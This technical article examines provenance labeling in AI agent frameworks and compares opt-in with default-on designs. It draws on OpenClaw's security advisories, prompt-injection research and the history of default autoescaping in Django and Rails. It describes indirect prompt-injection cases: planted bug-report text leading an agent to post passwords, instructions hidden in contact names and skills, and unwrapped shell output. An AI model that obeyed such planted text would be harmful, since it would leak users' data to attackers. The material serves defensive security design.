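# Opt-in and default-on provenance labeling in agent frameworks

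## What is a provenance label, and what makes a path uncovered?

A provenance label is metadata that records where data came from and how far a program may trust it. Programmers have long used such labels to keep secrets from leaking and to keep strangers' data out of sensitive operations, and they now apply them to AI agents. An agent is a program that gives a large language model tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a file system, and lets it choose which to use next. Agents take in a lot of text that neither their developer nor their user wrote, and some of it may contain an attacker's instructions.

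Developers usually build agents on a framework, a library that supplies the code most agents need. The framework's designers can leave each developer to mark or clean outside text wherever it enters (opt-in labeling), or they can have the framework treat all outside text as untrusted until a developer exempts it (default-on labeling). Either approach can produce a secure agent if nobody makes a mistake. But if a developer overlooks a place where outside text enters, that text goes unmarked under opt-in labeling, while default-on labeling still treats it as untrusted.

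### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which an agent runs. The developer writes a system message with general instructions, and the user adds a task. The program sends both to the model with a description of the available tools. The model returns either a plain-language answer, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a request to run a specific tool with specific arguments. After a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the tool result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. In a long task, tool results can fill much of the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at one time.

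The model never executes anything itself. Costa and colleagues point out that the surrounding application has to decide whether to run a call the model requests, so the application can check the call first. The application keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool), but joins the list into a single string before passing it to the model.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) uses the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. The agent has four tools. `read_issue` fetches an issue, which is a bug report or request that anyone can post on the project's page. `read_file` and `write_file` open and change files in the code repository, and `post_comment` publishes a reply under the issue. A stranger could file an issue about a failed build and add a paragraph asking the agent to open a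 file of passwords and post the contents. A human reader would see a normal report with an odd footer, but the model receives the report and the added paragraph in one tool result. If it complies, it calls `read_file` and then `post_comment`, which puts the passwords on a public page.

Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker has no access to the agent and plants text where the agent is likely to find it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described the attack when most people assumed that only the user prompts the model, and demonstrated it against Bing's chat service and code-completion engines. Issue-sorting agents have since proved vulnerable in practice. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* reported a researcher's test in which a public issue led an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows to copy text from a private repository into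 a public comment. The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* page records a February 2026 case in which an unknown outside actor reportedly used prompt injection in a coding tool's issue-triage workflow as one step towards publishing an unauthorized release.

Models can mistake the role of a passage even when it is tagged, although developers train them to give a system message more authority than a tool result. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well models keep track of roles internally. They trained small classifiers on identical passages inside different role tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they took a conversation about gardening and replaced its tags with one user tag around the whole text. The passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. This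 test used one open model, but they found the same pattern in others. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers measured the least role confusion, and 70% of the time where they measured the most.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. In SQL injection, an older attack, text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers can stop it with parameterized queries, which make the database engine handle commands and values separately. A model has no comparable separation because it only predicts the next token. He would treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and rely on ordinary code to limit what it can do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack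 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) offers more hope for the long run, listing research into typed regions of the context and into training models to respect labels. But it also says that delimiters, role labels and written warnings create no hard boundary.

On either view, a provenance label that has to stop an attack in today's frameworks belongs in the framework's own code, outside the text that the model receives. The open-source agent OpenClaw instead uses wrapping, which puts markers and a warning around outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. Wrapping can make an attack harder, as David C acknowledges, but it depends on how the model responds to the markers.

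### Sources, sinks and labels

A source is any point where data enters the agent, and a sink is any action whose effect matters for security. In the triage agent, `read_issue` is a source, while `post_comment` and `write_file` are sinks. `read_file` is also a source, since outside contributors may have written some of the files, but it is easy to overlook. Storage can turn a sink into a source. For example, a hostile issue can influence a note that the agent writes today and reads back tomorrow as its own. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes how one manipulated memory entry can affect several agents and later sessions.

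A provenance label usually has two parts. The integrity label marks data as untrusted if an attacker could have influenced it and trusted otherwise, and the confidentiality label records who may see it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) phrases these as the questions "what sources influenced this data?" and "who may observe this data?" The answers are independent. A stranger's issue is untrusted and public, while a password file is private, and trusted if only maintainers can edit it.

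The conversation also needs a label, because anything in it can shape the next tool call. The usual rule takes the stricter value for each part of the label. Costa and colleagues express this rule with a lattice, an ordered set of labels with an operation, called the join and written ⊔, for combining them. For integrity, the set is {T, U}, trusted and untrusted, with T ⊑ U. Since T ⊔ U = U, one untrusted input makes the whole conversation untrusted. If confidentiality labels are lists of permitted readers, the join is the intersection of the lists, so only someone who may read two documents may read a text that draws on both.

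Microsoft's documentation of the same example shows that these labels let the framework stop the attack on the triage agent even if the planted text completely deceives the model. After `read_issue`, the context is untrusted and public. After `read_file` reads the passwords, it is untrusted and private. When the model tries to call `post_comment`, the framework checks the context's label against the rule for that sink, which allows only public material, and blocks the call. If the planted text had led the model to change a build script instead, the rule on `write_file` would have blocked that call because the context was untrusted.

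A taint is an untrusted label that follows data into anything derived from it. By 1975 the ADEPT operating system already tracked the secrecy levels of all the data that went into a file and gave the output the highest of those levels. Tracking is cruder with language models because they paraphrase and merge their inputs. Nobody can tell from a summary which sentences of which issue shaped it, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* identifies this as a point where labels get lost. The standard remedy, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), is to give a model's output the join of the labels of all its inputs. This is cautious, but it can lead to what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as a "label explosion", in which labels accumulate until every piece of data carries all of them and tracking them serves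 no purpose.

Endorsement is a deliberate step that lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. A maintainer who reads an issue and approves it for automatic processing endorses it. A developer might also endorse the output of code that reduces each issue to one of a few fixed categories, judging that an attacker gains nothing by choosing among "bug", "question" and "feature request". The corresponding step for confidentiality is declassification, the planned release of secret data.

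An uncovered path is a route by which outside data reaches the model or a sink without the intended label or check. Suppose the triage agent's developer labels issue bodies as untrusted. Months later, a colleague adds a tool that lists the titles of open issues but leaves them unlabeled, overlooking that strangers write titles too. Someone else gives the agent a memory, but the code that saves summaries drops their labels. A third change adds a tool for closing issues, with no rule about untrusted context. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes provenance as a connection between sources, transformations and sinks, and the three changes break that connection at a source, a transformation and a sink, respectively.

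An uncovered path leads to a breach only if an attacker finds it and the model follows the attacker's instructions. Coverage doesn't guarantee safety, because if a design requires only wrapping, a wrapped path counts as covered even though the model may still follow the text inside the markers.

### Three separate defaults

"Default-on" can describe three different settings, and people often confuse them.

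| Question | Opt-in answer | Default-on answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent have the labeling mechanism at all? | Only if a developer attaches it | Yes, unless a developer removes it |
| What label does unlabeled outside data get? | Trusted | Untrusted |
| What does a sink do if nobody has declared a rule for it? | It runs in any context | It refuses to run in an untrusted context |

A framework can be default-on in one row and opt-in in another. For example, Microsoft's FIDES middleware protects only the agents to which a developer attaches it, but its documented default is to treat unlabeled tool output as untrusted. Some of Microsoft's other prototypes are also mixed. *Information-flow control*, a Microsoft article, describes label checks in GitHub's command-line coding assistant that are off until the user sets a flag. It also includes a sample policy for a messaging tool that denies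 every message unless a rule allows it.

The rows also depend on each other. If the triage agent treats unlabeled data as untrusted but lets sinks without a rule run, the new issue-closing tool will run even in a context labeled untrusted, because it has no rule. With those two settings reversed, the framework would block the tool in an untrusted context, but it would treat the unlabeled issue titles as trusted, so the block would never trigger. If the developer never attached the mechanism, the other two settings have no effect. A design fails open if a forgotten step lets an action through, and fails closed if it blocks the action. A framework has to be default-on in all three rows to fail closed no matter which of these steps someone forgets.

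### The chance of at least one gap

A simple calculation shows why the default matters more as an agent grows. Let outside data enter by *n* paths, and let developers forget to label each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. They cover any given path with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one gap is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

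If developers must label 40 paths by hand and have a 2% chance of forgetting each one, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If the framework labels all 40 by default and developers exempt three, each with a 2% chance of being exempted wrongly, the chance of a gap falls to 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. To match that by hand, developers would have to forget no more than about one path in 660. At 100 paths, the opt-in figure rises to 87%, while the default-on figure stays at 6% as long as the number of exemptions does not grow.

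The 40, the three and the 2% are illustrations, not measurements, and the model behind them rests on assumptions that can fail.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but real omissions probably cluster. A developer who does not think of error messages as outside data will leave every error message unlabeled. In the extreme case, where a single misunderstanding determines whether all 40 paths are labeled, the chance of any gap is only 2%, but any gap means all 40 paths are open. The expected number of gaps is 0.8 whether or not mistakes are independent. So the formula probably overstates how often an opt-in agent has a gap and understates the number of gaps when there are any. Exemptions can cluster too. A developer who changes one setting so that all tool output counts as trusted opens every path with a single exemption.

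The assumption of equal error rates is also doubtful. Reviewers can search the code for exemptions but not for forgotten labels, which suggests that wrong exemptions should be rarer. But they could also be more common, because a developer may write an exemption when the protection has just blocked something they urgently need. Even so, each of the three exemptions would have to be wrong about 24% of the time before the chance of a gap under default-on labeling reached 55%. The assumption that developers stop at three exemptions may be weaker. If the protection is so inconvenient that they exempt 20 paths, the chance of a gap is 33% even at the original 2% error rate.

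The case for default-on labeling depends most on a complete choke point, a place in the code where all outside data must pass and the framework labels it. Data that takes another route gets no default label. If ten of the 40 paths bypass the choke point and developers must label them by hand, the chance of a gap rises from 6% to 23%. If even one path bypasses it and nobody labels that path, a gap is certain. Microsoft's support for GitHub's assistant so far covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server, and none from other servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Memory can also create gaps. Even if every tool result passes through the choke point, the agent may save a summary without its label and later read it back by a route that the designers did not treat as a source.

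### Fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

This argument draws on the eight design principles for protecting information in computers that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* reviews these principles, two of which apply directly to labels.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless somebody has granted it, rather than allow access unless somebody has forbidden it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They reasoned that the designers of a large system will always give some objects too little thought, and that refusing access to those objects is safer. The later review compares the principle to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and staff may use only in an emergency.

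The principle concerned access, so it needs some adapting for agents. A triage agent that could not read public issues would be useless. Default-on labeling lets the agent read outside text but prevents that text from influencing sinks until somebody allows it.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It makes the choke-point assumption a requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. A provenance label in the framework's code is meant to provide this, and experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that role tags inside the prompt do not. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check. The same caution applies to endorsement. If a maintainer approves an issue on Monday and its author edits it on Tuesday,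 the approval should lapse.

They gave one more reason for fail-safe defaults, which the gap formula leaves out. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in one that excludes tends to let something through, which normal use may never reveal. If the triage agent labels by default and its developer forgets to exempt a trusted build log, `write_file` fails in the first test that reads the log. If labeling is opt-in and the developer forgets to label issue titles, every ordinary test still passes.

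## What goes wrong when each call must sanitize its own input?

Per-call sanitization depends on each tool's author remembering to call the sanitizing function, and a tool that omits the call still works normally. OpenClaw, which connects a language model to its user's messaging apps and computer, is a well-documented example because its code is public and researchers filed hundreds of security advisories against it in early 2026.

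### The techniques

The simplest technique is wrapping. In the triage agent, `read_issue` would return the issue's text unchanged between two marker lines, or delimiters, under a note that the model should ignore any instructions inside. Whoever writes `read_issue` has to add the wrapping call, and so does whoever later writes the tool that lists issue titles.

Spotlighting can also change the text itself. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Besides delimiters, they tried datamarking, which puts a special character between words throughout a passage, and encoding, which converts the passage using a scheme such as Base64. Capable models can decode the passage, but weaker ones make mistakes. The system message has to explain the mark or the code, so developers have to keep that explanation consistent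 with the transformation. If a tool skips the transformation, its output looks like ordinary text and the explanation doesn't apply to it.

To detect attacks, a filter compares text with a list of suspicious phrases, while a detection classifier is a model trained to score how much a passage resembles an injection. The developer decides whether to block flagged text, remove part of it or only log it. Text that passes usually reaches the agent's model unchanged, with nothing to show that it came from outside.

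A framework could apply any of these techniques at a single point that every call passes through. They become per-call when developers add them to each tool separately, much as web developers once escaped HTML by hand.

### OpenClaw's wrapper

Mint Security's *When AI Agents Browse Unprotected*, an audit of version 2026.2.9, describes OpenClaw's main defence against planted instructions, a function called `wrapExternalContent`. The function first replaces any copies of its own boundary markers in the text, so that an attacker can't end the untrusted block early. It then adds the real markers, a line naming the source, and a notice that the content is untrusted and that the model should not treat it as commands. For email and webhooks (automatic messages from other services), OpenClaw also checks the text against a list of phrases typical of injections, but it only logs matches.

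The audit found that the search for copied markers missed some near copies. Later versions put a random identifier that an attacker cannot predict in each pair of markers. According to the OpenClaw documentation page *Prompt injection*, the wrapping step now also removes control strings that some self-hosted models read as the start of a new role. A path that skips the wrapper therefore loses this protection as well as the markers and the notice.

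Mint Security searched the code for every use of the wrapping functions and listed eight paths.

| Path into the model | Wrapped in 2026.2.9? |
|---|---|
| `web_fetch`, which downloads a page | Yes |
| Web search through Perplexity | Yes |
| Web search through Brave | Yes |
| Web search through Grok | No |
| Metadata from messaging channels | Yes |
| Sessions started by email or webhooks | Yes |
| Output of `exec`, which runs shell commands | No |
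| Skill files | No |

The Grok gap looks like a simple oversight, since the other two search providers had the call.

Skill files are a harder case. A skill is a text file that teaches the agent a task. Users can download skills from a public registry, which listed 6,461 in mid-February 2026. Wrapping a skill would defeat its purpose, because the notice would tell the model to ignore instructions the user installed. A skill instead needs endorsement before the agent loads it. OpenClaw scans skills for suspicious code at installation, but *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) found no signature check. It also found that the model receives a stranger's skill with the same authority as the operator's own instructions. The paper describes a skill, presented as a finance tool, that used this authority to have the agent pass on installation instructions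 for malware.

### Shell commands and scheduled sessions

The shell gap matters most because a shell command can fetch almost anything. Mint Security illustrates it with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Moltbook's skill tells the agent to read posts with `curl`, a command-line download program. The agent runs `curl` through `exec`, which returns the posts without markers. If the skill had told the agent to open the same address with `web_fetch`, the posts would have been wrapped. So a skill's author, who may have no connection with OpenClaw, can decide whether the wrapper runs, perhaps without knowing it exists. Mint Security cites research that found hidden injections in about 2.6% of Moltbook posts, and notes that any skill downloading text through the shell has the same gap.

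The audit recommends wrapping shell output whenever the command makes a network request. That would cover Moltbook's skill, but OpenClaw would have to recognize such commands from their text, and it has struggled with a similar problem. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three independent flaws in its list of permitted commands, all caused by the checker and the shell interpreting the same text differently. A script can also download a page without naming `curl` in the command, or save the page to a file that the agent prints later. Wrapping all shell output would avoid the need to identify these commands, but it would also mark the agent's own directory listings as untrusted.

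OpenClaw failed to wrap the opening messages of scheduled sessions for a different reason. It can wake an agent at set intervals, and Moltbook's skill has agents check the site every 30 minutes. When a session started without the user, version 2026.2.9 used the session's name to decide whether to wrap the opening message. The function `isExternalHookSession` returned true for names beginning with `hook:`, which OpenClaw gave to sessions started by email and webhooks. Scheduled sessions had names beginning with `cron:`, so the function returned false and OpenClaw treated their opening messages as trusted.

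The session name served as a provenance label, but it recorded how the session started, which is weak evidence of who wrote the text. In email and webhook sessions, wrapping was on by default, and a developer had to set `allowUnsafeExternalContent`, which a code comment marks as dangerous, to turn it off. This default did not protect scheduled sessions, because the code never reached the check for that setting.

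Mint Security found a similar gap at the sink. OpenClaw's approval system denies shell commands by default, but only two of the three code branches for running commands called the approval check. The third was meant for commands inside a sandbox, a container that confines them, and its developers apparently assumed that the container made approval unnecessary. But this branch was the default and the container was off by default, so commands ran directly on the user's machine despite the "deny" setting. Mint Security worked from the source code and describes no real attack by this route. OpenClaw's current documentation describes a safer design. If the sandbox is off, the automatic setting uses one of the branches that had the check, and an explicit request for the sandbox fails without running the command.

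### Repairs, one call at a time

OpenClaw's developers closed the Grok gap in a change titled *fix(tools): correct Grok response parsing for xAI Responses API*. One edited line passes Grok's answer through the wrapper, but the title and changelog entry mention only a parsing problem, so a user reading the changelog would not learn that the gap had existed. The two new tests check that the parser finds the text but don't check for markers, so a developer could later delete the wrapper call without failing either test. Mint Security confirmed that version 2026.2.12 wraps Grok's results.

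OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden untrusted web tool transcripts* still works tool by tool, although the release notes for that version (OpenClaw, 2026) also announce a broader change that sounds like default-on labeling, to "treat browser/web content as untrusted by default". The developers added wrapper calls at six places in the browser tool, covering page snapshots, lists of open tabs and console messages. They also stopped the raw details of tool results from going back to the model in later turns and summaries, using a helper function that they copied into two files.

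This change improved coverage, and its tests, unlike the earlier ones, check for the markers. It also gave web and browser results a provenance label, a field in the framework's own data that records their source and marks them as untrusted. However, nothing in the change reads that field before a tool runs, and a new tool still starts with neither the markers nor the field. As late as June 2026, OpenClaw's development kit for search plugins imported the wrapping function, which suggests that each provider's code still has to call it.

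In spring 2026, OpenClaw's developers closed another gap, which none of the eight paths in the audit covered. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes how OpenClaw put a contact's name or a location's label directly into the prompt when a user shared one with the agent. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenClaw marked web content as untrusted but not message objects. In Imperva's tests, the agent followed instructions hidden in a contact's name, a contact file and a location label. Version 2026.4.23 moved these fields into a separate channel for untrusted metadata.

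Imperva also hid an instruction in an image. OpenClaw did not wrap the image in markers either, but the model ignored the instruction. Imperva reports no test of the same contact inside markers, so it is unknown whether markers would have stopped the other attacks.

It is unclear whether OpenClaw now wraps shell output. A September 2026 copy of its documentation describes wrapping for tools that fetch or read content and for incoming channel messages, but does not mention shell output. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* states only that completed calls "return command output directly", which could describe wrapped or unwrapped text. Until the developers document otherwise, it is safer to assume that a page downloaded through the shell reaches the model without markers.

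### Events that counted as trusted

Even where OpenClaw had a trust label, some code paths left it out. OpenClaw inserts short notices into a conversation when something happens in the background, such as a command finishing. It presents trusted notices to the model as "System:" events, which gives them more authority than ordinary tool output.

In April 2026, a series of advisories described outside or lower-trust text that ended up in these trusted notices. OSV's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, covers output from background tasks. OpenClaw was meant to lower the trust level when a background shell command finished, but it skipped that step for commands run on the local machine. The problem affected versions up to 2026.4.2, and version 2026.4.8 fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2026-43534* describes the same mistake with metadata from external hooks, fixed in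 2026.4.10. An advisory reproduced by Vulners, another vulnerability database, reports the same mistake with messages that wake the agent.

The clearest example came later that month. According to GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026), a webhook could start a scheduled run, and OpenClaw would then add the run's output to the main conversation's event queue. The code that added it left out the setting `trusted: false`, and because labeling was opt-in, the output appeared as a trusted system event. If events had been untrusted by default, the same omission would have left the output marked as untrusted. The developers fixed this case in version 2026.4.20, after fixing the same kind of mistake at least twice before.

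The severity ratings for these flaws vary widely. The hook-metadata flaw is rated critical, at 9.3 out of 10, while the text of the last advisory rates its flaw as low, on the grounds that a wrong label can strengthen an injection but does not by itself bypass authentication, tool policy or the sandbox. That is fair if those other defences are on, but OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default.

### What 470 advisories show

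Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied all 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. The advisories came in three waves of 73, 150 and 247. The researchers sorted them by the part of the system that contained the flaw and the stage of an attack it would help. For selected cases, they compared the code before and after the fix to find the cause.

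| Part of the system | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other components | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for shell commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Agent's context window | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider and messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

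Most of these problems, such as stolen credentials, unsafe file paths and commands that get past a checker, would remain even if the model's input were labeled perfectly. Only 11 concern the context window, where missing labels cause harm.

Eleven probably undercounts the labeling failures, though. Some appear in other rows, such as OpenClaw passing Slack events to the agent without sanitizing them. The study ended before the advisory about scheduled runs and Imperva's findings. OpenClaw's maintainers also usually close reports that demonstrate only prompt injection, with no bypass of another boundary, so many uncovered paths may never become advisories. The number of advisories for a component also depends partly on how many researchers examined it.

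The study's broader finding is that OpenClaw enforces trust separately in each layer and at each call site, with no common policy. For example, OpenClaw supports 15 messaging platforms, and a separate adapter for each one decides which senders to accept. In an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories, 13 described adapters that identified senders by a changeable display name or username instead of the platform's permanent identifier. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for checking identity would have prevented all 13.

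Ordinary testing did not reveal this mistake. The Telegram adapter had a passing test that required it to accept senders by username. When the developers fixed the mistake, they kept the test and reversed its expected result.

Four of the advisories about the context window describe data that nobody had thought could carry instructions: Slack channel metadata, headers from an error log, names of linked resources, and parts of file paths. Developers who write a wrapper call for each source are likely to miss ones like these, because they first have to recognize that an attacker can write to them.

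One repair in the study instead recorded where each message came from. OpenClaw lets one agent session send a message to another, and it stored these messages under the user role because model providers expect user and assistant turns to alternate. The receiving model could not tell another agent's message from its user's. The developers kept the role but added a provenance field that marks a message as coming from an outside user, another session or the system itself. When OpenClaw rebuilds a conversation, it adds a short note to messages from other sessions, and the code that saves memories skips them. This provenance label is part of the framework's own code and is stored with the message, but each piece of code that reads the history still has to check it.

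### Text that was wrapped and obeyed anyway

In all these gaps, text reached the model without its intended markers. The model may obey planted text even when the markers are in place.

How often attacks succeed depends on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. Hines and colleagues found that spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks from more than 50% to below 2%, but those attacks were fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences, including spotlighting and several detection classifiers. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

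Newer models do resist better. OpenClaw's documentation cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios. Among the models it lists, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the models may have complied more often than these rates suggest. Even at 0.5% per attempt, a persistent attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 independent attempts. According to the same page, adaptive human attackers have had success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences.

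Laboratory attackers usually get many attempts and can see how the model responds, while a stranger who plants text in a bug report may get one attempt and no feedback. The adaptive results therefore probably overstate the risk for some agents. This difference matters less for OpenClaw, because anyone can install a copy and practise against the same wrapper in private.

How much it helps to wrap another path therefore depends on the attacker. Suppose that attacks succeed 50% of the time on unwrapped text and 2% of the time on wrapped text, roughly as in the original spotlighting experiments. If five of eight paths are wrapped, an attacker who picks a path at random succeeds 20% of the time, while one who has read the code picks an unwrapped path and succeeds 50% of the time. Wrapping the other three paths would lower both rates to 2%. But if the attacker has learned to succeed 80% of the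 time on wrapped text, wrapping those three paths helps very little.

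## What happened when web templates began escaping by default?

Web developers once had to clean outside text by hand wherever a page displayed it, much as OpenClaw's developers do for text that enters a prompt. The developers of Django, a web framework for Python, made this cleaning automatic by default in 2007, and those of Ruby on Rails, a similar framework for Ruby, did the same in 2009.

### Cross-site scripting in two lines

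A template is a web page with gaps that the server fills in for each visitor. This one, in Django's notation, shows a blog comment and a link to its author's homepage:

```
<p>{{ comment }}</p>
<a href="{{ homepage }}">Author's homepage</a>
```

Suppose somebody types a `<script>` element into a site's comment box and the server copies it into the page unchanged. Each reader's browser then runs the script as if the site's developer had written it. This attack is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. The script can do whatever the reader can do on the site, and may be able to copy the cookie that keeps the reader logged in.

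HTML escaping prevents this by replacing characters that have special meaning in HTML. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, which a browser displays as `<` without starting a tag. Readers see exactly what the commenter typed, and the browser doesn't run any of it as code.

Before templates escaped by default, a Django developer had to write `{{ comment|escape }}` to escape a comment, and a Rails developer had to call the `h` function on every value.

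### The argument over Django's default

In *Proposal*, a message to Django's developers, SmileyChris (2006) suggested escaping every template variable unless the template's author opted out. SmileyChris reasoned that nearly all templates produce HTML, most variables need escaping, and people will miss some.

Several developers objected to escaping by default. Derek Anderson pointed out that HTML, JavaScript and database queries each need a different kind of escaping, and asked which kind the framework would apply. He also expected automatic escaping to create a false sense of security. Others didn't want a framework to change their data without being asked, and one thought developers who forget to escape should be more careful. Jacob Kaplan-Moss, one of Django's lead developers, opposed the change because it would break every existing template. He preferred a tag that switched escaping on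 for part of a template. Another developer, Gábor Farkas, replied that people who forget to escape a variable would also forget the tag.

The debate resumed a year later, when Radziej (2007), in *Autoescaping*, offered an updated patch that left escaping off by default. James Bennett disliked automatic escaping but argued that it had to be on, because the people who needed it would never turn it on, while those who didn't would know how to turn it off. Luke Plant said that he sometimes forgot to escape a value despite his experience, and that the same mistake had appeared in Django's own administration pages. Kaplan-Moss had by then changed his mind and wrote of "an almost moral obligation" to protect inexperienced developers. Malcolm Tredinnick, who had written the patch, thought the choice of default hardly mattered.

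They also had to decide where a developer could turn escaping off. Tom Tobin wanted one setting for a whole site. Kaplan-Moss refused, because developers share Django applications, and an application written for one setting would misbehave on a site with the other. In 2006 Simon Willison, whose ideas the patch built on, had given the example of a template that is safe on its author's site but gains an XSS hole when a friend installs it on a site where escaping is off. Tobin then proposed escaping only in files with names ending in `.html`. Plant objected that a developer who moved a template from program code into a file could change its behaviour without noticing.

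Django's *AutoEscaping proposal* puts the switch for automatic escaping in the template, where a reviewer can see it. Escaping is on unless the text is inside an `{% autoescape off %}` block or the program turns it off for that page. The design also gives already-escaped strings their own type so that Django doesn't escape them twice. For example, a filter that turns a user's notes into HTML can mark its output with this type. The developers added automatic escaping to Django's main code on 14 November 2007.

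The older framework Zope had escaped variables by default long before Django did, as Faassen (2007) pointed out the same day in *zope has auto-escaping by default of variables to protect against XSS attacks*, amused that people considered it news. The Python template engine Jinja2, released in July 2008, offered automatic escaping but left it off by default, according to Willison's weblog. Willison considered Jinja2 almost a drop-in replacement for Django's template language. A developer who moved templates from Django to Jinja2 could therefore lose the escaping they relied on without changing the templates.

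### How Rails 3 escapes a value

Koziarski (2009), in *On-By-Default XSS escaping*, proposed bringing Django's approach to Rails. His design treated every string as unsafe until some code marked it safe. Ruby already had a taint flag for marking untrusted strings, but only some database drivers set it. Treating strings as unsafe by default meant Rails did not have to rely on the drivers to mark them.

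Katz explains the mechanism in *SafeBuffers and Rails 3.0*. In the template `<p><%= comment %></p>`, the `<%= %>` marks serve the same purpose as Django's double braces.

1. Rails creates a SafeBuffer to hold the finished page. A SafeBuffer is a string with its own versions of the operations that add text to the end.
2. Rails adds `<p>` without checking it, because the developer typed it into the template.
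3. Rails adds the comment. It is a plain string, so the buffer escapes it first. If it were another SafeBuffer, the buffer would add it unchanged.
4. Rails adds `</p>`, again without a check.

A developer who wants to insert real HTML can call `html_safe` on a string, which wraps it in a SafeBuffer, or call `raw` in a template, which inserts a value without escaping it. Despite its name, `html_safe` does not check or clean the text. It only marks the text as safe on the developer's word, and if the developer is wrong, the page has an XSS vulnerability. But reviewers can search the code for both names.

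Rails also has helpers, functions that produce pieces of HTML. The `tag` helper, for instance, escapes the attribute values it receives, builds the tag around them and marks the result as safe.

In the first version of this design, every string in the program carried a safety flag, and Rails replaced Ruby's operations for joining strings so that the flag would follow the text. Katz found that this slowed pages down, and that the slowdown grew with the number of values in a template. The SafeBuffer moved the check to the point where text enters the page, called the sink in agent terminology, so strings that never reach a page add no overhead.

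### Moving existing applications

One developer maintaining an application with more than 600 views (page templates) asked whether he could switch it over one part at a time. Koziarski said no. He expected almost everything to keep working, and wanted developers to think about each place where they did not want escaping.

Developers could prepare before Rails 3 arrived. Pivotal Labs' *Prevent Cross-site Scripting Attacks with Rails 2.3.5 and rails_xss* (2009) describes a plugin, `rails_xss`, that made Rails 2.3.5 escape by default. Existing calls to `h` still worked and did not escape the text twice. Developers mainly had to fix their own helpers that produced HTML, by marking the output as safe or calling `raw`. Ruby on Rails' *3.0 release notes* advised developers to upgrade to version 2.3.5 first and check that their applications still ran.

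Rails' own developers had missed a helper too. Pivotal Labs found that `button_to`, which should draw a button, filled the page with visible HTML code because nobody had marked its output as safe. The mistake was harmless, and anyone who opened the page could see it. One developer made use of this, according to the notes with a copy of the *RailsXss* plugin. They installed the plugin to find out what Rails 3 would break, fixed what they could find, and asked users to report any other escaped HTML they saw.

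*XSS Protection by Default in Rails 3.0* predicted small changes for existing applications and more trouble for books and tutorials. One book had told readers to type `h` everywhere and remove it only once they were convinced it was safe. The new advice was to do nothing in most cases and add `raw` or a cleaning function when necessary.

### Text that bypassed the SafeBuffer

The new default covered only templates that wrote to a SafeBuffer. Haml, a popular alternative to Rails' standard ERB templates, kept its own buffer, and its maintainer asked what the plan was (Weizenbaum, in *XSS and Alternate Template Engines*). Koziarski answered that other engines would work as before and could opt in to escaping. Katz objected that Rails was telling people they had XSS protection by default when another engine "drives a big truck through that firewall".

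Katz suggested that Rails show a warning during development when a template engine did not escape its output. Koziarski doubted this would help, because Rails could detect only that an engine had returned something other than a SafeBuffer, which is correct behavior for an engine that produces PDF files. He offered to change the publicity to say that only ERB and Builder templates were safe. Both had a point, since Rails could not control a buffer it did not own, but a developer who had read "on by default" had no reason to check. An agent framework is in the same position when it labels the results of its built-in tools and leaves other suppliers' tools to label their own.

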